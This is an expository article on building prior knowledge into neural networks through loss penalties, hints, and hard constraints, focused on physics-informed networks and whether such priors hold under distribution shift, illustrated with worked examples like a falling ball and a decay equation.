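# Teaching neural networks prior knowledge through training signals, and whether it holds in new conditions

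## What a prior is, and why it should help in new conditions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on a collection of examples, compares its outputs with the right answers (the labels), computes a single number for the mismatch (the loss), and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The network's builders want it to work on inputs outside that collection. They usually also know something about the task. For example, they may know that a dropped object accelerates at a constant rate, or that a photograph of a mole still shows the same mole when turned upside down. They can build such knowledge into training through extra examples, penalties, rewards or intermediate targets, and they hope the knowledge will still help on inputs the examples don't cover.

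### Three measurements and two curves

A finite set of examples never settles which function produced it. Suppose someone drops a steel ball from an 80-metre tower and measures its height at release, after one second and after two seconds: 80, 75.1 and 60.4 metres. The curve

$$h(t) = 80 - 4.9t^2$$

passes through all three points. So does

$$h(t) = 80 - 4.9t^2 + 5t(t-1)(t-2),$$

because the added term is zero at exactly those three times. After that the curves part company. At three seconds the plain parabola gives 35.9 metres and the curve with the added term gives 65.9, which would mean that the ball had turned round and started to climb. At four seconds the heights are 1.6 metres and 121.6 metres, the latter well above the top of the tower. A fourth measurement would rule out this particular rival, but not the next one: whatever the list of times, there is a term that vanishes at all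 of them and nowhere else, and adding any multiple of it gives another curve through every point.

People choose the parabola because they know about gravity or because they like simple curves, and neither reason comes from the measurements. In *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, Stewart and Ermon (2016) informally state the general point that, by the "no free lunch" theorems, every learning algorithm has to assume something about its problem to work at all.

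The same thing happens with real networks, where the rivals are harder to see. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors with equally good scores on held-out data (examples from the same source that the engineers kept back for testing). If the procedure responds only to that score, which predictor it returns depends on accidents, such as the random numbers from which training starts. These predictors can behave very differently once conditions change.

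### Priors, biases and constraints

An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution among those that fit the data equally well. Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples, and Gordon and Desjardins start from this definition in their 1995 survey. Every learner has an inductive bias, whether or not anyone intended it. A *prior* is an assumption about the task, made before anyone sees the training data, that favours some solutions over others. Teaching a network a prior means giving it an inductive bias that agrees with that assumption.

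*Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), a survey of ways to combine knowledge with data, defines knowledge as "validated information about relations between entities in certain contexts", so not every assumption counts. The context matters because information validated in one context may not hold in another. For example, physicists validated the law of free fall for objects on which air resistance is small, so that validation doesn't cover a feather falling through air.

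A *training signal* is anything that shapes the weights during training: examples, labels, terms in the loss, rewards, or the outputs of a teacher network. These signals impose *soft constraints*. A penalty or reward encourages the network to satisfy them, but the network can still violate them. A *hard constraint* is built into the architecture, so every output satisfies it whatever the weights are.

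Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows how the same knowledge can be given to a network as a fixed constraint or a soft preference. A convolutional network, a standard design for images, applies the same small filter at every position in the picture. This builds in the assumption that an object's location should not change how the network detects it. For a soft version, Wilson suggests starting with a general network without shared filters, then penalising connections that a convolutional network would lack and differences between weights that it would share. The general network can still depart from the convolutional pattern if doing so improves its fit to the data enough to outweigh the penalty.

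Designers often want to teach a network an *invariance*, which means that a given change to the input, such as a rotation, leaves the output unchanged. They may also want to teach a *concept*, a property that people can name and label, such as the colour of a bird's wing. Concept bottleneck models, for example, first predict concepts and then use only those concepts to predict the label.

### A loss with two terms

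Most of the methods for teaching a prior minimise some version of one objective:

$$L(f) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)}_{\text{data loss}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r(f, z_j)^2}_{\text{prior loss}}$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\ell$ measures the mismatch between its output for the input $x_i$ and the label $y_i$, and $r$ measures how far the network departs from the prior at the input $z_j$. When the prior is an equation, $r$ is the *residual*, the amount by which the output fails to satisfy it. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the prior matters relative to the data. von Rueden and colleagues include a third term in this objective that expresses a general preference for simple functions, and they point out that the prior term contains no labels. Engineers can therefore compute it at inputs for which they have no labels. An added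 loss term is the most common way to include prior knowledge among the papers that *Meta Learning not to Learn* (2025) reviews. A network trained this way with a physical equation as the prior is called a physics-informed neural network.

For the falling ball, the equation sets the acceleration to −9.8 metres per second squared, so the residual is the curve's second derivative plus 9.8. The parabola has a residual of zero everywhere. The rival curve has a residual of $30(t-1)$, which is −30 at release, zero after one second and 30 after two. The mean of its squares over these three measured times is 600. Both curves have a data loss of zero, so the parabola has the lower total loss for any positive $\lambda$.

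The size of the weight starts to matter when the data and the prior disagree. Suppose that the measurements, taken alone, suggest an acceleration of 9.0 rather than 9.8, and that each loss grows as the square of the distance from its own favourite value. The total is then $(a-9.0)^2 + \lambda(a-9.8)^2$, and the minimum lies at

$$a = \frac{9.0 + 9.8\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the answer is 9.0, with $\lambda = 1$ it is 9.4, and with $\lambda = 100$ it is 9.79. The large weight corrects an error if the disagreement came from a faulty stopwatch, but it removes a real effect if air resistance slowed the ball.

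If the weight is too small, the network can fit noise and violate the prior, just as it could without the added term. If the weight is too large, the network satisfies the prior but fits the measurements poorly. This is a serious problem because most priors allow many different solutions. The law of free fall determines how the curve bends but not where it starts, so a ball that starts at 20 metres satisfies it as well as one that starts at 80. Some priors even allow solutions that ignore the input. Stewart and Ermon note that a network trained only to report motion at constant velocity can meet that requirement by giving the same position for every image.

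Two papers on physics-informed networks, *Data vs. Physics* (2021) and *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data* (2026), describe choosing the weight as choosing a point on a Pareto front, the set of solutions where neither loss can fall without the other rising. If the front has a sharp corner, the corner is a natural choice, because moving past it lowers one loss slightly but raises the other a lot. Both losses are measured under the training conditions, though, so a good compromise there may not be good in new conditions.

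### Where knowledge can enter

Changing the loss is one of several ways to add prior knowledge. Von Rueden and colleagues divide a machine-learning pipeline into four components (the training data, the hypothesis set, the learning algorithm and the final hypothesis) and sort methods by the component to which the knowledge is added. The hypothesis set is the collection of functions the architecture can represent, and the final hypothesis is the function that training produces. The table gives an example from their survey for each component, with a version for the falling ball.

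| Component | Example from the survey | For the falling ball | Can the network violate the prior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Simulation results alongside real measurements | Computed heights for three and four seconds as extra examples | Yes |
| Hypothesis set | The architecture of a convolutional network | A network that outputs only a starting height and speed, from which a fixed formula draws the curve | No, if the architecture encodes the prior exactly |
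| Learning algorithm | An extra loss term for a law of physics | A penalty on any acceleration other than −9.8 | Yes |
| Final hypothesis | Discarding predictions that conflict with known constraints | Rejecting any prediction in which the ball rises | Yes, but the check catches it |

Training signals work through the data and the learning algorithm. A check on the final hypothesis catches bad outputs but does not change the weights. The boundaries are not perfectly sharp, since the survey's hypothesis set and learning algorithm categories both include methods in which a rule-based teacher network trains a student network. Researchers still use the scheme. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) repeats the four stages, and *Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models* (2026) uses them to compare soft penalties for breaking an equation with models that have a solver for the equation built in.

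### Hints

The two-term loss is much older than today's networks. Abu-Mostafa (1992), in *A Method for Learning from Hints*, defined a hint as a known property of the target function and showed how to turn nearly any such property into an error measure. If the target is an odd function, so that $f(-x) = -f(x)$, the error of a candidate $g$ at $x$ is $(g(x) + g(-x))^2$. If the target is invariant under some change that takes $x$ to $x'$, the error is $(g(x) - g(x'))^2$. If the target never decreases, the error for a pair with $x < x'$ is $(g(x) - g(x'))^2$ when $g(x) > g(x')$, and zero otherwise. Training then minimises a weighted sum of all these errors, with the ordinary labelled examples counted as one more hint. Abu-Mostafa also recognised that badly balanced weights leave some hints "over-learned" and others "under-learned".

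He was building on his own 1990 work on invariance hints, which others had already taken up. Al-Mashouq and Reed (1991) argued in *Including Hints in Training Neural Nets* that hints speed up learning by shrinking the space of solutions. They also simulated what happens when the hint contains errors.

In the 1992 paper, Abu-Mostafa observed that instead of giving a hint's error a larger weight, one can draw proportionally more examples of that hint, and the total error then estimates the same weighted sum. Penalizing a network for treating a picture and its mirror image differently is therefore closely related to training it on many mirrored pictures. Abu-Mostafa's later review, *Hints* (1995), calls such examples "virtual".

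Abu-Mostafa preferred to build a hint directly into the model where possible, because this gives its full benefit, and to use soft constraints, in the form of penalties, in other cases. Wilson takes nearly the opposite view, that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, because real data may respect a symmetry only approximately. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) also warns that hard biases can restrict a model too much. Abu-Mostafa and Wilson disagree less than it seems, because they consider different cases. A hint in the 1992 sense is true of the target by definition, and Abu-Mostafa's preference is hard to fault when a property is exactly true, whereas Wilson has in mind designers who are only fairly sure that the property holds.

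The theory of hints does not cover a network that learns in one set of conditions and is then used in another. Abu-Mostafa's setting has one probability distribution over inputs, and he measures success on that same distribution.

### Four ways in which conditions change

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which people use it. Engineers call a test *in-distribution* if it draws its cases from the training conditions and *out-of-distribution* if it does not. Formally, a shift is a change in the joint distribution $p(x, y)$, which describes how often each combination of input $x$ and label $y$ occurs. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts shifts by which part of this distribution changes. For taught knowledge, there are four cases to distinguish.

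**Inputs outside the trained range.** *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then runs at night, when brightness and contrast take unfamiliar values. This is called covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes but the right answer for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. The correct label for a pedestrian, for example, is the same at night. Covariate shift also includes milder changes, in which familiar inputs become more or less frequent. The hard case is when the training data contained nothing similar to the new inputs.

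**A reversed spurious correlation.** A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. In the standard illustration, which *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) uses, cows in the training pictures stand on grass and camels stand on sand, so a network can classify the animals from the ground alone. Such a network would mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) distinguishes this case, where familiar shapes and colours appear in new combinations, from the case where a colour never appeared in training.

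D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish two cases, and a prior lowers the training score in only one of them. In the first, the animal's shape is enough to identify it, so a network that uses shape and one that uses the ground can score equally well in training, and a prior in favour of shape doesn't lower the score. In the second, the spurious feature carries information that the rest of the picture lacks. For example, doctors draw surgical ink around skin lesions they find suspicious, partly because of things a photograph doesn't show. The most accurate network on such photographs has to use the ink, so a prior against using it will lower the training score, even if it helps later.

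**The mix of cases can change.** Suppose a network flags 90 per cent of the scans from patients with a certain disease and 10 per cent of the scans from healthy people. In a specialist clinic where a third of patients have the disease, about 82 per cent of the flagged patients are ill. In a screening programme where one person in a hundred has it, the figure is about 8 per cent. Ill people's scans look the same in both places, as do healthy people's, but the proportion of ill people differs. Most authors call this label shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls it prior probability shift, where "prior" means the base rate, not the knowledge a designer wants to teach.

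**A changed relation between input and label.** Here $p(y \mid x)$ changes, while $p(x)$ can stay the same. This is usually called concept shift. If the tower were on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the input "two seconds after release" would still be familiar, but the right answer would be 76.8 metres instead of 60.4.

### The argument in four premises

*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) describes adding background knowledge in the hope that the network will be more likely to generalise beyond its training examples. An argument to support that hope needs four premises.

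1. *Truth.* The prior holds in the new conditions.
2. *Uptake.* After training, the network satisfies the prior on the training inputs.
3. *Reach.* If the network satisfies the prior on the training inputs, it also satisfies it on the new ones.
4. *Relevance.* If the prior is true in the new conditions and the network satisfies it there, the errors that the shift would otherwise have caused disappear.

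It follows that the network avoids those errors in the new conditions. The argument is valid, but each of its four premises can fail while the other three hold. In practice the premises mostly hold or fail by degrees, but cases where each one holds or fails completely are easier to think about. For example, a network might receive the time since release and predict the height of the ball. It learns from the first two seconds of falls from the 80-metre tower, with a penalty on any acceleration other than −9.8, and must then predict the height at four seconds. The correct answer on Earth is 1.6 metres.

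On the Moon, the prior fails only the requirement that it be true. The network satisfies the law in training and still satisfies it at four seconds, so it predicts a height of 1.6 metres when the real ball is still 67 metres up. The prior is about the quantity that changed, gravity, but has the wrong value for it. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) makes the general point that whether an inductive bias helps or hurts depends on what is true of the task, and a bias that helps in one place can hurt in another.

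Uptake can fail if $\lambda$ is too small. If $\lambda$ is one billionth, the curve that climbs back above the tower adds only 0.0000006 to the loss, so training may well stop with that curve in place. The network would then predict 121.6 metres. The law is still correct and relevant to the task, and a network that had learned it might have applied it well past two seconds.

It is harder to notice when the penalty covers too short a period, because the network satisfies the law at every time the engineers check. If they choose a sensible weight but compute the penalty only between zero and two seconds, the network follows the parabola perfectly inside that interval. Beyond it, where no signal applied, the network's curve continues in a straight line at the speed the ball had reached, 19.6 metres per second, and arrives at 21.2 metres.

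Finally, if the network is used on a tower 90 metres high without being given the height, the ball still accelerates at 9.8 m/s² and the network's curve still bends correctly, but every prediction is 10 metres too low. The law of free fall is true and the network follows it. Only the law's relevance has failed, because the error lies in the starting height, which the law does not fix.

The size of an error in new conditions does not identify which premise failed, but the residual helps narrow it down. Computed on the training inputs, it tests whether the network learned to follow the law (uptake), and on the new inputs it tests whether the network still follows the law there (reach). Neither test needs new labels. A network that passes both can still be wrong, as in the Moon and taller-tower examples. Telling those two cases apart requires measuring real heights in the new conditions and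 checking whether they satisfy the law.

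## A known equation as a penalty in the loss

Scientists often know the equation that a quantity obeys without knowing the quantity itself. An engineer may know how heat moves through a metal bar, for example, but not how hot the middle will be in an hour. A physics-informed neural network learns the quantity by training with the equation's residual as the prior term in the two-term loss above.

### From an equation to a loss

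The network stands for the unknown solution. Its inputs are a position $x$ and a time $t$, and its output $u_\theta(x,t)$ is an estimate of the temperature there, where $\theta$ denotes the weights. Many physical laws have the form

$$u_t + \mathcal{N}(u) = 0,$$

where $u_t$ is the rate at which $u$ changes over time and $\mathcal{N}(u)$ contains everything else, usually slopes and curvatures in space. To check the network against the law, a program needs those derivatives. A network is a long chain of simple operations, each with a textbook derivative, so the program can apply the chain rule along the whole chain and get the exact derivative of the output with respect to $x$ or $t$. This technique, automatic differentiation, is the one that training software already uses to find how the loss changes with each weight. Putting the derivatives into the left-hand side of the equation gives the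 residual at that point.

Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, use the original form of the loss, which Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis published in 2019:

$$L(\theta) = \alpha\,\frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i=1}^{N_u}\big|u_\theta(x_i,t_i)-u_i\big|^2 \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{j=1}^{N_f}\big|r_\theta(x_j,t_j)\big|^2.$$

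The data loss covers the state at the start and the conditions at the edges, which the engineers know in advance. The prior loss covers the residual $r_\theta$ at *collocation points*. These points need no labels, so the engineers can place them wherever the equation holds. In one of their main experiments, Fesser and colleagues used 10,000 collocation points but only 120 known values, 80 at the start and 40 at the edges. The original version gives both terms the same weight, $\alpha = \beta = 1$.

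### A wrong curve with zero loss

The equation $u' = -u$ with $u(0) = 1$ shows what this loss can and can't do. It describes decay at a rate proportional to the amount left. Every multiple of $e^{-t}$, including the zero function, has a residual of zero, so the known starting value is needed to pick out the right solution, $u(t) = e^{-t}$.

Now suppose that the engineers place all their collocation points between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$. The function

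$$v(t) = e^{-t} + \max(0,\,t-1)^3$$

also starts at 1 and also has a residual of zero at every one of those points. The added term is zero until $t = 1$ and then grows so smoothly that the curve has no visible kink. At $t = 2$ it gives 1.135, while the true value is 0.135. Training won't necessarily find this particular curve, but the loss gives no reason to prefer the true one.

The residual accounts for the whole error. Let $\delta = v - u$ be the error and $r = v' + v$ the residual of $v$. Since $u' + u = 0$, subtraction gives $\delta' + \delta = r$. Multiplying by $e^t$ turns the left side into the derivative of $e^t\delta$, and integrating from 0 to $t$ gives

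$$\delta(t) = e^{-t}\,\delta(0) + \int_0^t e^{-(t-s)}\, r(s)\, ds.$$

The error at time $t$ is therefore the decayed starting error plus a weighted integral of the residuals since then, in which older residuals count for less. For the wrong curve, the starting error is zero and $r(s) = 3(s-1)^2 + (s-1)^3$ after $s = 1$. The weighted integral up to $t = 2$ is exactly 1, and all of it accumulates between 1 and 2, where the engineers had no points.

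The engineers can fix this by placing points there as well. Over that second interval the wrong curve has a mean squared residual of 2.94, so its loss is no longer low. If training brings the residual below 0.01 everywhere between 0 and 2, and the starting value is exact, the formula limits the error at $t = 2$ to 0.0086. The engineers don't have to measure $u$ after the start, but they must know how far ahead they will use the network, and the equation must hold that far. The residual must also stay small between the points, and a common precaution is to draw new random points at every training step.

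The effect of a residual depends on the equation. For the growth equation $u' = u$, the factor in the integral becomes $e^{t-s}$, so the error caused by an old residual grows instead of fading. A constant residual of 0.01 from $t = 0$ to $t = 10$ then leads to an error of about 220, although the solution itself is about 22,000 by then.

### Four equations beyond the training period

Fesser and colleagues measured how well networks predict times beyond the last collocation point. For each of four standard equations, they trained a network with four layers of 50 units on times from 0 to 0.5, then tested it on times up to 1. The diffusion equation describes how heat or dye spreads. The diffusion-reaction equation in their test is closely related, but its solution combines five waves instead of one. Burgers' equation is a simple model of a fluid in which smooth waves steepen into sharp fronts,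 and the Allen-Cahn equation describes a mixture that separates into two phases.

All four networks fitted the training period almost perfectly. The networks for the diffusion and diffusion-reaction equations also did well afterwards, and the learned diffusion-reaction curve was still very close to the true one at $t = 1$. The errors became far larger for the Burgers and Allen-Cahn equations. In every case the error grew exponentially after the training period, but it started from very different levels.

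In terms of the four premises, this is a failure of reach. The paper reports that a standard network on Burgers' equation had an error of 0.003 inside the training period and 0.53 outside it. Its mean absolute residual rose from 0.008 to 1.20. So the network had learned to satisfy the equation inside the training period but stopped satisfying it outside.

Once a network fitted the training period well, Fesser and colleagues found that more layers, more units, longer training or a different activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit) made almost no difference to the error at later times. Adding collocation points didn't help either. The decay example suggests why, since all the extra points lay before $t = 0.5$, where the residual was already close to zero, and so couldn't rule out any of the curves that go wrong later.

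That leaves the question of why two of the equations went well. Any wave-like shape is a sum of simple waves of different frequencies, and its Fourier spectrum lists how much of each frequency it contains. Other researchers had suspected that solutions with high frequencies cause the trouble, since neural networks tend to learn low frequencies more easily. Fesser and colleagues found that most of the error lay in the low frequencies. An architecture designed to make high frequencies easier to learn had errors between 0.54 and 0.80 on Burgers' equation, no better than the standard network's 0.53. They also constructed a family of equations with solutions

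$$u(x,t) = e^{-t}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\sin(jx)}{j},$$

in which a larger $K$ adds higher frequencies. Their networks extrapolated well even with 20 frequencies.

What predicted failure was a change in the *mix* of frequencies over time. To measure it, the authors rescale the spectrum at each time so that it sums to one, form the running totals $F_1(k)$ and $F_2(k)$ for two times, and compute

$$W = \sum_k \big|F_1(k) - F_2(k)\big|.$$

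If a wave only shrinks to half its height, the distance is zero, because rescaling removes differences in height. If a wave of frequency 1 turns into a wave of frequency 3, the running totals differ by 1 at frequencies 1 and 2, so the distance is 2. The distance between any two times is zero for the diffusion and diffusion-reaction solutions, but not for the Burgers and Allen-Cahn solutions, because those change shape.

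Networks trained on 50 versions of Burgers' equation and 50 versions of the Allen-Cahn equation, with different physical constants, had larger errors on versions with larger shifts in the spectrum. Two more complicated cases fitted this pattern. The nonlinear Schrödinger equation has a shifting spectrum, and the largest relative errors for the two parts of its solution were 0.94 and 4.27. The Beltrami flow, a three-dimensional fluid motion without such a shift, had relative errors of about 0.01.

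This is good evidence about where these networks fail, but it is less useful for predicting failure. Computing the shift requires the true solution at the later times, and someone who has that solution no longer needs the network. An engineer could only estimate the shift from a similar equation that is already solved. The paper also offers no theory of why the shift matters, and its authors knew of no theoretical work on extrapolation by physics-informed networks. The earlier theory it cites, by Mishra and Molinaro (2022), covers only inputs inside the training range.

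### What the 82 per cent refers to

Fesser and colleagues report in their abstract that transfer learning, in which a network starts from what it learned on related problems, reduces extrapolation errors by "up to 82%". They first trained one network on Burgers' equation with three different viscosities. They then froze every layer except the last and trained that layer on a fourth viscosity, using times up to $t = 0.5$. The first stage also stopped at $t = 0.5$ in one variant, but ran to $t = 1$ in the other. The table gives their reported relative errors after $t = 0.5$.

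| Equation | From scratch | Related equations, to $t = 0.5$ | Related equations, to $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.383 | 0.189 | 0.072 |
| Schrödinger, real part | 0.944 | 0.630 | 0.423 |
| Schrödinger, imaginary part | 4.276 | 2.963 | 2.074 |
| Diffusion-reaction | 0.038 | 0.051 | 0.043 |

The 82 per cent figure comes from Burgers' equation with a first stage that ran to $t = 1$. That stage placed collocation points in the period later used for testing, though for other viscosities. An engineer who can penalise three related equations up to $t = 1$ can usually do the same for the target equation, and then there is no need to extrapolate. The fairer figure for extrapolation is 51 per cent, from the first stage that stopped at $t = 0.5$. That is still a real gain, and it suggests that a network can learn a useful bias from equations related to the one it has to solve.

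However, the combined loss on Burgers' equation inside the training period rose from 0.0025 to 0.033 with the longer first stage. The method also didn't improve results on the diffusion-reaction equation, whose spectrum doesn't shift.

### New input functions instead of later times

Each network so far stands for a single solution. Engineers often want one that solves a whole family of problems, so that they can enter, say, the load on a beam and read off how the beam bends. New conditions then mean new input functions. Queiruga, Gutman-Solo and Jiang (2026), in *Interpretability and Generalization Bounds for Learning Spatial Physics*, which first appeared in 2025, study this with linear equations, mainly the Poisson equation

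$$-k\,\frac{d^2u}{dx^2} = f(x), \qquad u(0) = u(1) = 0,$$

where $f$ is the input and $u$ the solution. They built 25 datasets of 10,000 examples each. In 24 of them the inputs were polynomials, sines or cosines of increasing complexity, and in the last they were random functions made of straight pieces. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on the other 24.

For the simplest model, a matrix $W$ that turns the values of $f$ on a grid into the values of $u$, they prove what gradient descent finds. If $A$ is the correct matrix, $W^0$ the starting weights and $UU^T$ the projection onto the space that the training inputs span, training ends at

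$$W^* = A\,UU^T + W^0(I - UU^T).$$

The model becomes exactly right on combinations of the inputs it trained on and keeps its starting weights for everything else. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the second number is always zero in training. The weights that multiply the second number never affect the loss, so training never changes them, and more examples of the same kind don't help. In the experiments, the squared error was often about ten billion times larger for test inputs outside the training space.

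Queiruga and colleagues also tested a physics-informed DeepONet, a network designed to map input functions to solutions. They trained it on the equation's residual and the boundary conditions. The pattern still appeared but was less pronounced, partly because the network's error was already higher on its own training data. They conclude that even the strongest physical priors may not make up for the choice of training data.

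That conclusion depends on where they applied the penalty. Their loss summed the residual over the training inputs only, so it didn't penalize errors on other inputs, just as the decay penalty didn't penalize errors after $t = 1$. The same fix is available, because computing the residual for a new $f$ doesn't require knowing its solution. Their results show that coverage matters. When they trained the matrix on functions made of straight pieces, which can take any values on the grid, it recovered the correct operator. With real measurements, choosing such a broad set of inputs may be impossible.

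Their other theorem is about a prior that is slightly false. Computers often approximate a derivative by differences between neighbouring grid points, which makes the imposed equation slightly wrong. Queiruga and colleagues consider estimating the constant $k$ with such a scheme. When the training inputs are polynomials of high enough degree, the relative error in $k$ is roughly proportional to $\Delta x^q$, where $\Delta x$ is the grid spacing and $q$ the accuracy order of the scheme. Even unlimited noise-free data don't remove this error, and inputs of higher degree increase it. When they estimated $k$ with a physics-informed network instead, the error also grew with the degree.

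### When training fails to satisfy the equation

All this assumes that training brings the residual close to zero. Often it doesn't, usually because lowering one term of the loss raises another. In the decay example, the function that is zero everywhere has a residual of zero and fails only to match the starting value. If the starting value has a weight of 0.001, this useless solution has a total loss of only 0.001. *DAE-HardNet* (Golder, Roy and Hasan, 2025) describes a similar problem in equations that set a sum of curvatures to zero. A network can lower that residual by making all the curvatures small, which pushes it towards a nearly flat solution.

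Raising the weight on the known values too far slows progress on the equation, because training then mostly improves the fit at the boundary. *Adaptive Hard–Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving* (Nguyen, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and explains that the loss terms can differ in size by several orders of magnitude. With a small boundary weight, the network can violate the boundary values even when its equation residual is low.

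Derivatives also make the loss badly conditioned, which means that it is very steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Suppose that an estimate of the Poisson solution (with $k=1$) contains errors $a_m\sin(m\pi x)$ for $m = 1, \dots, 10$. Taking two derivatives multiplies each error by $(m\pi)^2$, so the mean squared residual is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{m=1}^{10}(m\pi)^4 a_m^2.$$

The loss is 10,000 times as steep for the tenth wave as for the first, but plain gradient descent uses one step size for both. If that size removes the tenth wave's error in one step, each step reduces the first wave's error by only one part in 10,000, and halving it takes about 6,900 steps. A real network doesn't store each wave's height as a separate weight, so the numbers will differ, but equations with high-order derivatives create this kind of imbalance.

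Krishnapriyan and colleagues analysed such failures in 2021. According to Queiruga and colleagues, this analysis showed that physics-informed networks fail without controlled training strategies. One such strategy starts with an easy version of the equation, such as one for a slowly moving wave, and makes it harder in stages. Another trains the network on one short stretch of time after another, using the solution at the end of each stretch as the starting point for the next. Golder and colleagues credit these two strategies with reducing errors by orders of magnitude, though neither guarantees that the final network satisfies the equation.

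Other remedies adjust the weights during training. In one scheme that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a program tracks the size $G_i$ of each term's gradient and sets that term's weight in proportion to $1/G_i$. If two terms have gradients of size 100 and 1, their weights become about 0.01 and 0.99, so both have the same influence on training and neither dominates. But the weights then reflect the sizes of the gradients rather than how much the engineers trust the equation or the data.

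Some attempts to improve training have made extrapolation worse. Dynamic pulling, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes the weight updates to favour the equation term. Fesser and colleagues compared 77 networks trained this way with 60 ordinary ones on Burgers' equation. The networks trained with dynamic pulling had a considerably higher average extrapolation error, although a few did better than any ordinary one.

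### Building the known values in

One way to stop terms from competing is to remove one of them. Nguyen and colleagues write the solution as

$$u_\theta(x,t) = h(x,t) + m(x)\,v_\theta(x,t),$$

where $h$ takes the correct values on the boundary, $m$ is zero there, and $v_\theta$ is the network. The boundary values are then right whatever the weights are, and the loss needs no term for them. The corresponding form for the decay example is $u(t) = 1 + t\,v(t)$, which always starts at 1. The equation itself remains a soft constraint, so this form does nothing to prevent the error at $t = 2$ when the points stop at $t = 1$.

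On a Poisson problem in a square, the paper reports a relative error of $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ after 123 seconds of training, compared with $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ after 315 seconds when every condition was a penalty. It also reports large gains on two other equations, but those comparisons aren't fair. In the Burgers test, the function $h$ is the exact solution and the network's initial output is zero, so training begins at the right answer. In the convection test, the network's inputs include the exact solution, $\sin(x - \beta t)$.

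### Hard enforcement of the equation

Researchers have also tried to make the equation itself a hard constraint. Golder and colleagues add a projection layer after the network, which moves each output to a nearby one that satisfies the equation. Suppose a network for the decay equation predicts a value of 0.50 and a slope of −0.40. The equation requires the slope to be minus the value, and the nearest pair that does this is 0.45 and −0.45. Their layer is more elaborate than this example because it treats the derivatives as separate unknowns and links them to the output through an approximation over a small step.

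They tested it on the reaction of carbon monoxide with oxygen over a catalyst, which follows one differential equation and two algebraic ones. The average violation on test data fell from 0.00385 with an ordinary penalty to about 0.000000009 with the projection layer, but the mean squared error of the predictions rose from 0.00013 to 0.00068. In another test, with two linked differential equations, the projection layer reduced both the violation and the error, so closer compliance with an equation can come with either better or worse accuracy.

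The tiny violations also need a careful reading, because Golder and colleagues compute them from the slopes that the layer outputs, which can differ from the slope of the curve through its successive values. In the decay example, the layer can output a value of 0.45 and a slope of −0.45 while the curve falls at a rate of only 0.40. The outputs would satisfy the equation even though the curve would not. In the carbon monoxide test, the mean squared gap between the two kinds of slope was 0.016, far larger than the violations. Golder and colleagues also suggest that users could skip the projection layer after training to save time on some problems, but that would make the hard constraint soft again.

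There are settings between soft and hard. Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona (2026), in *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference*, let the data decide how strictly to enforce a constraint. Suppose that a network predicts an acceleration of 9.0 with a variance of $\sigma^2$, while a law requires 9.8 with a tolerance of $\rho$, also a variance. The corrected prediction is

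$$9.0 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \rho}\,(9.8 - 9.0).$$

If the tolerance is zero, the equation acts as a hard constraint and the prediction becomes 9.8. If the tolerance is very large, the prediction stays at 9.0. The formula is the same compromise as in the falling-ball example, with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\rho$, except that training now estimates $\rho$.

The paper applies the method to a simulated lithium-ion battery with two constraints, one on voltages and one on heat. Accuracy was about the same as without the constraints, while the median violation fell more than a hundredfold for voltage and more than ten thousandfold for heat. Training greatly tightened the voltage tolerance but barely changed the heat tolerance, whose estimate on a logarithmic scale began at −2 with a spread of 1 and ended at −1.99 with a spread of 1.00. The paper interprets the looser heat tolerance as a sign that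 the method adapts to measurement noise, but these figures suggest that the data provided almost no information about this tolerance. The test cases also came from the same grid of currents and temperatures as the training cases, so a tolerance that suits them may be wrong under other conditions.

A further option is to place the equation inside a step-by-step solver. Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2025), in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning*, split the rate of change into a part that the engineers know and an unknown remainder, and train a network on the remainder alone. Each step has the form

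$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\,\big(f_{\text{known}}(x_k) + f_\theta(x_k)\big).$$

For a falling ball, the known part would be gravity and the network would learn air resistance. This design addresses the problem at $t = 2$ because the solver applies the same rule at every step, however long it runs. With no unknown part and a step of 0.1, the decay equation gives $0.9^{20} = 0.122$ at $t = 2$, close to the true 0.135, without any training. The learned part can still be wrong at later times. If its training data stop at $t = 1$, they cover only values between 0.37 and 1, and every later value is smaller.

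Spotorno and colleagues conjecture that this approach generalises better from limited data than an ordinary physics-informed network, though they don't claim that it always helps. They expect the largest benefit when the known physics accounts for much of the behaviour, the remainder is simple, and data are scarce. To keep quantities such as energy exactly constant, they add a projection after each step. This requires solving another system of equations each time, both in training and in use, and the constraints must be independent of one another.

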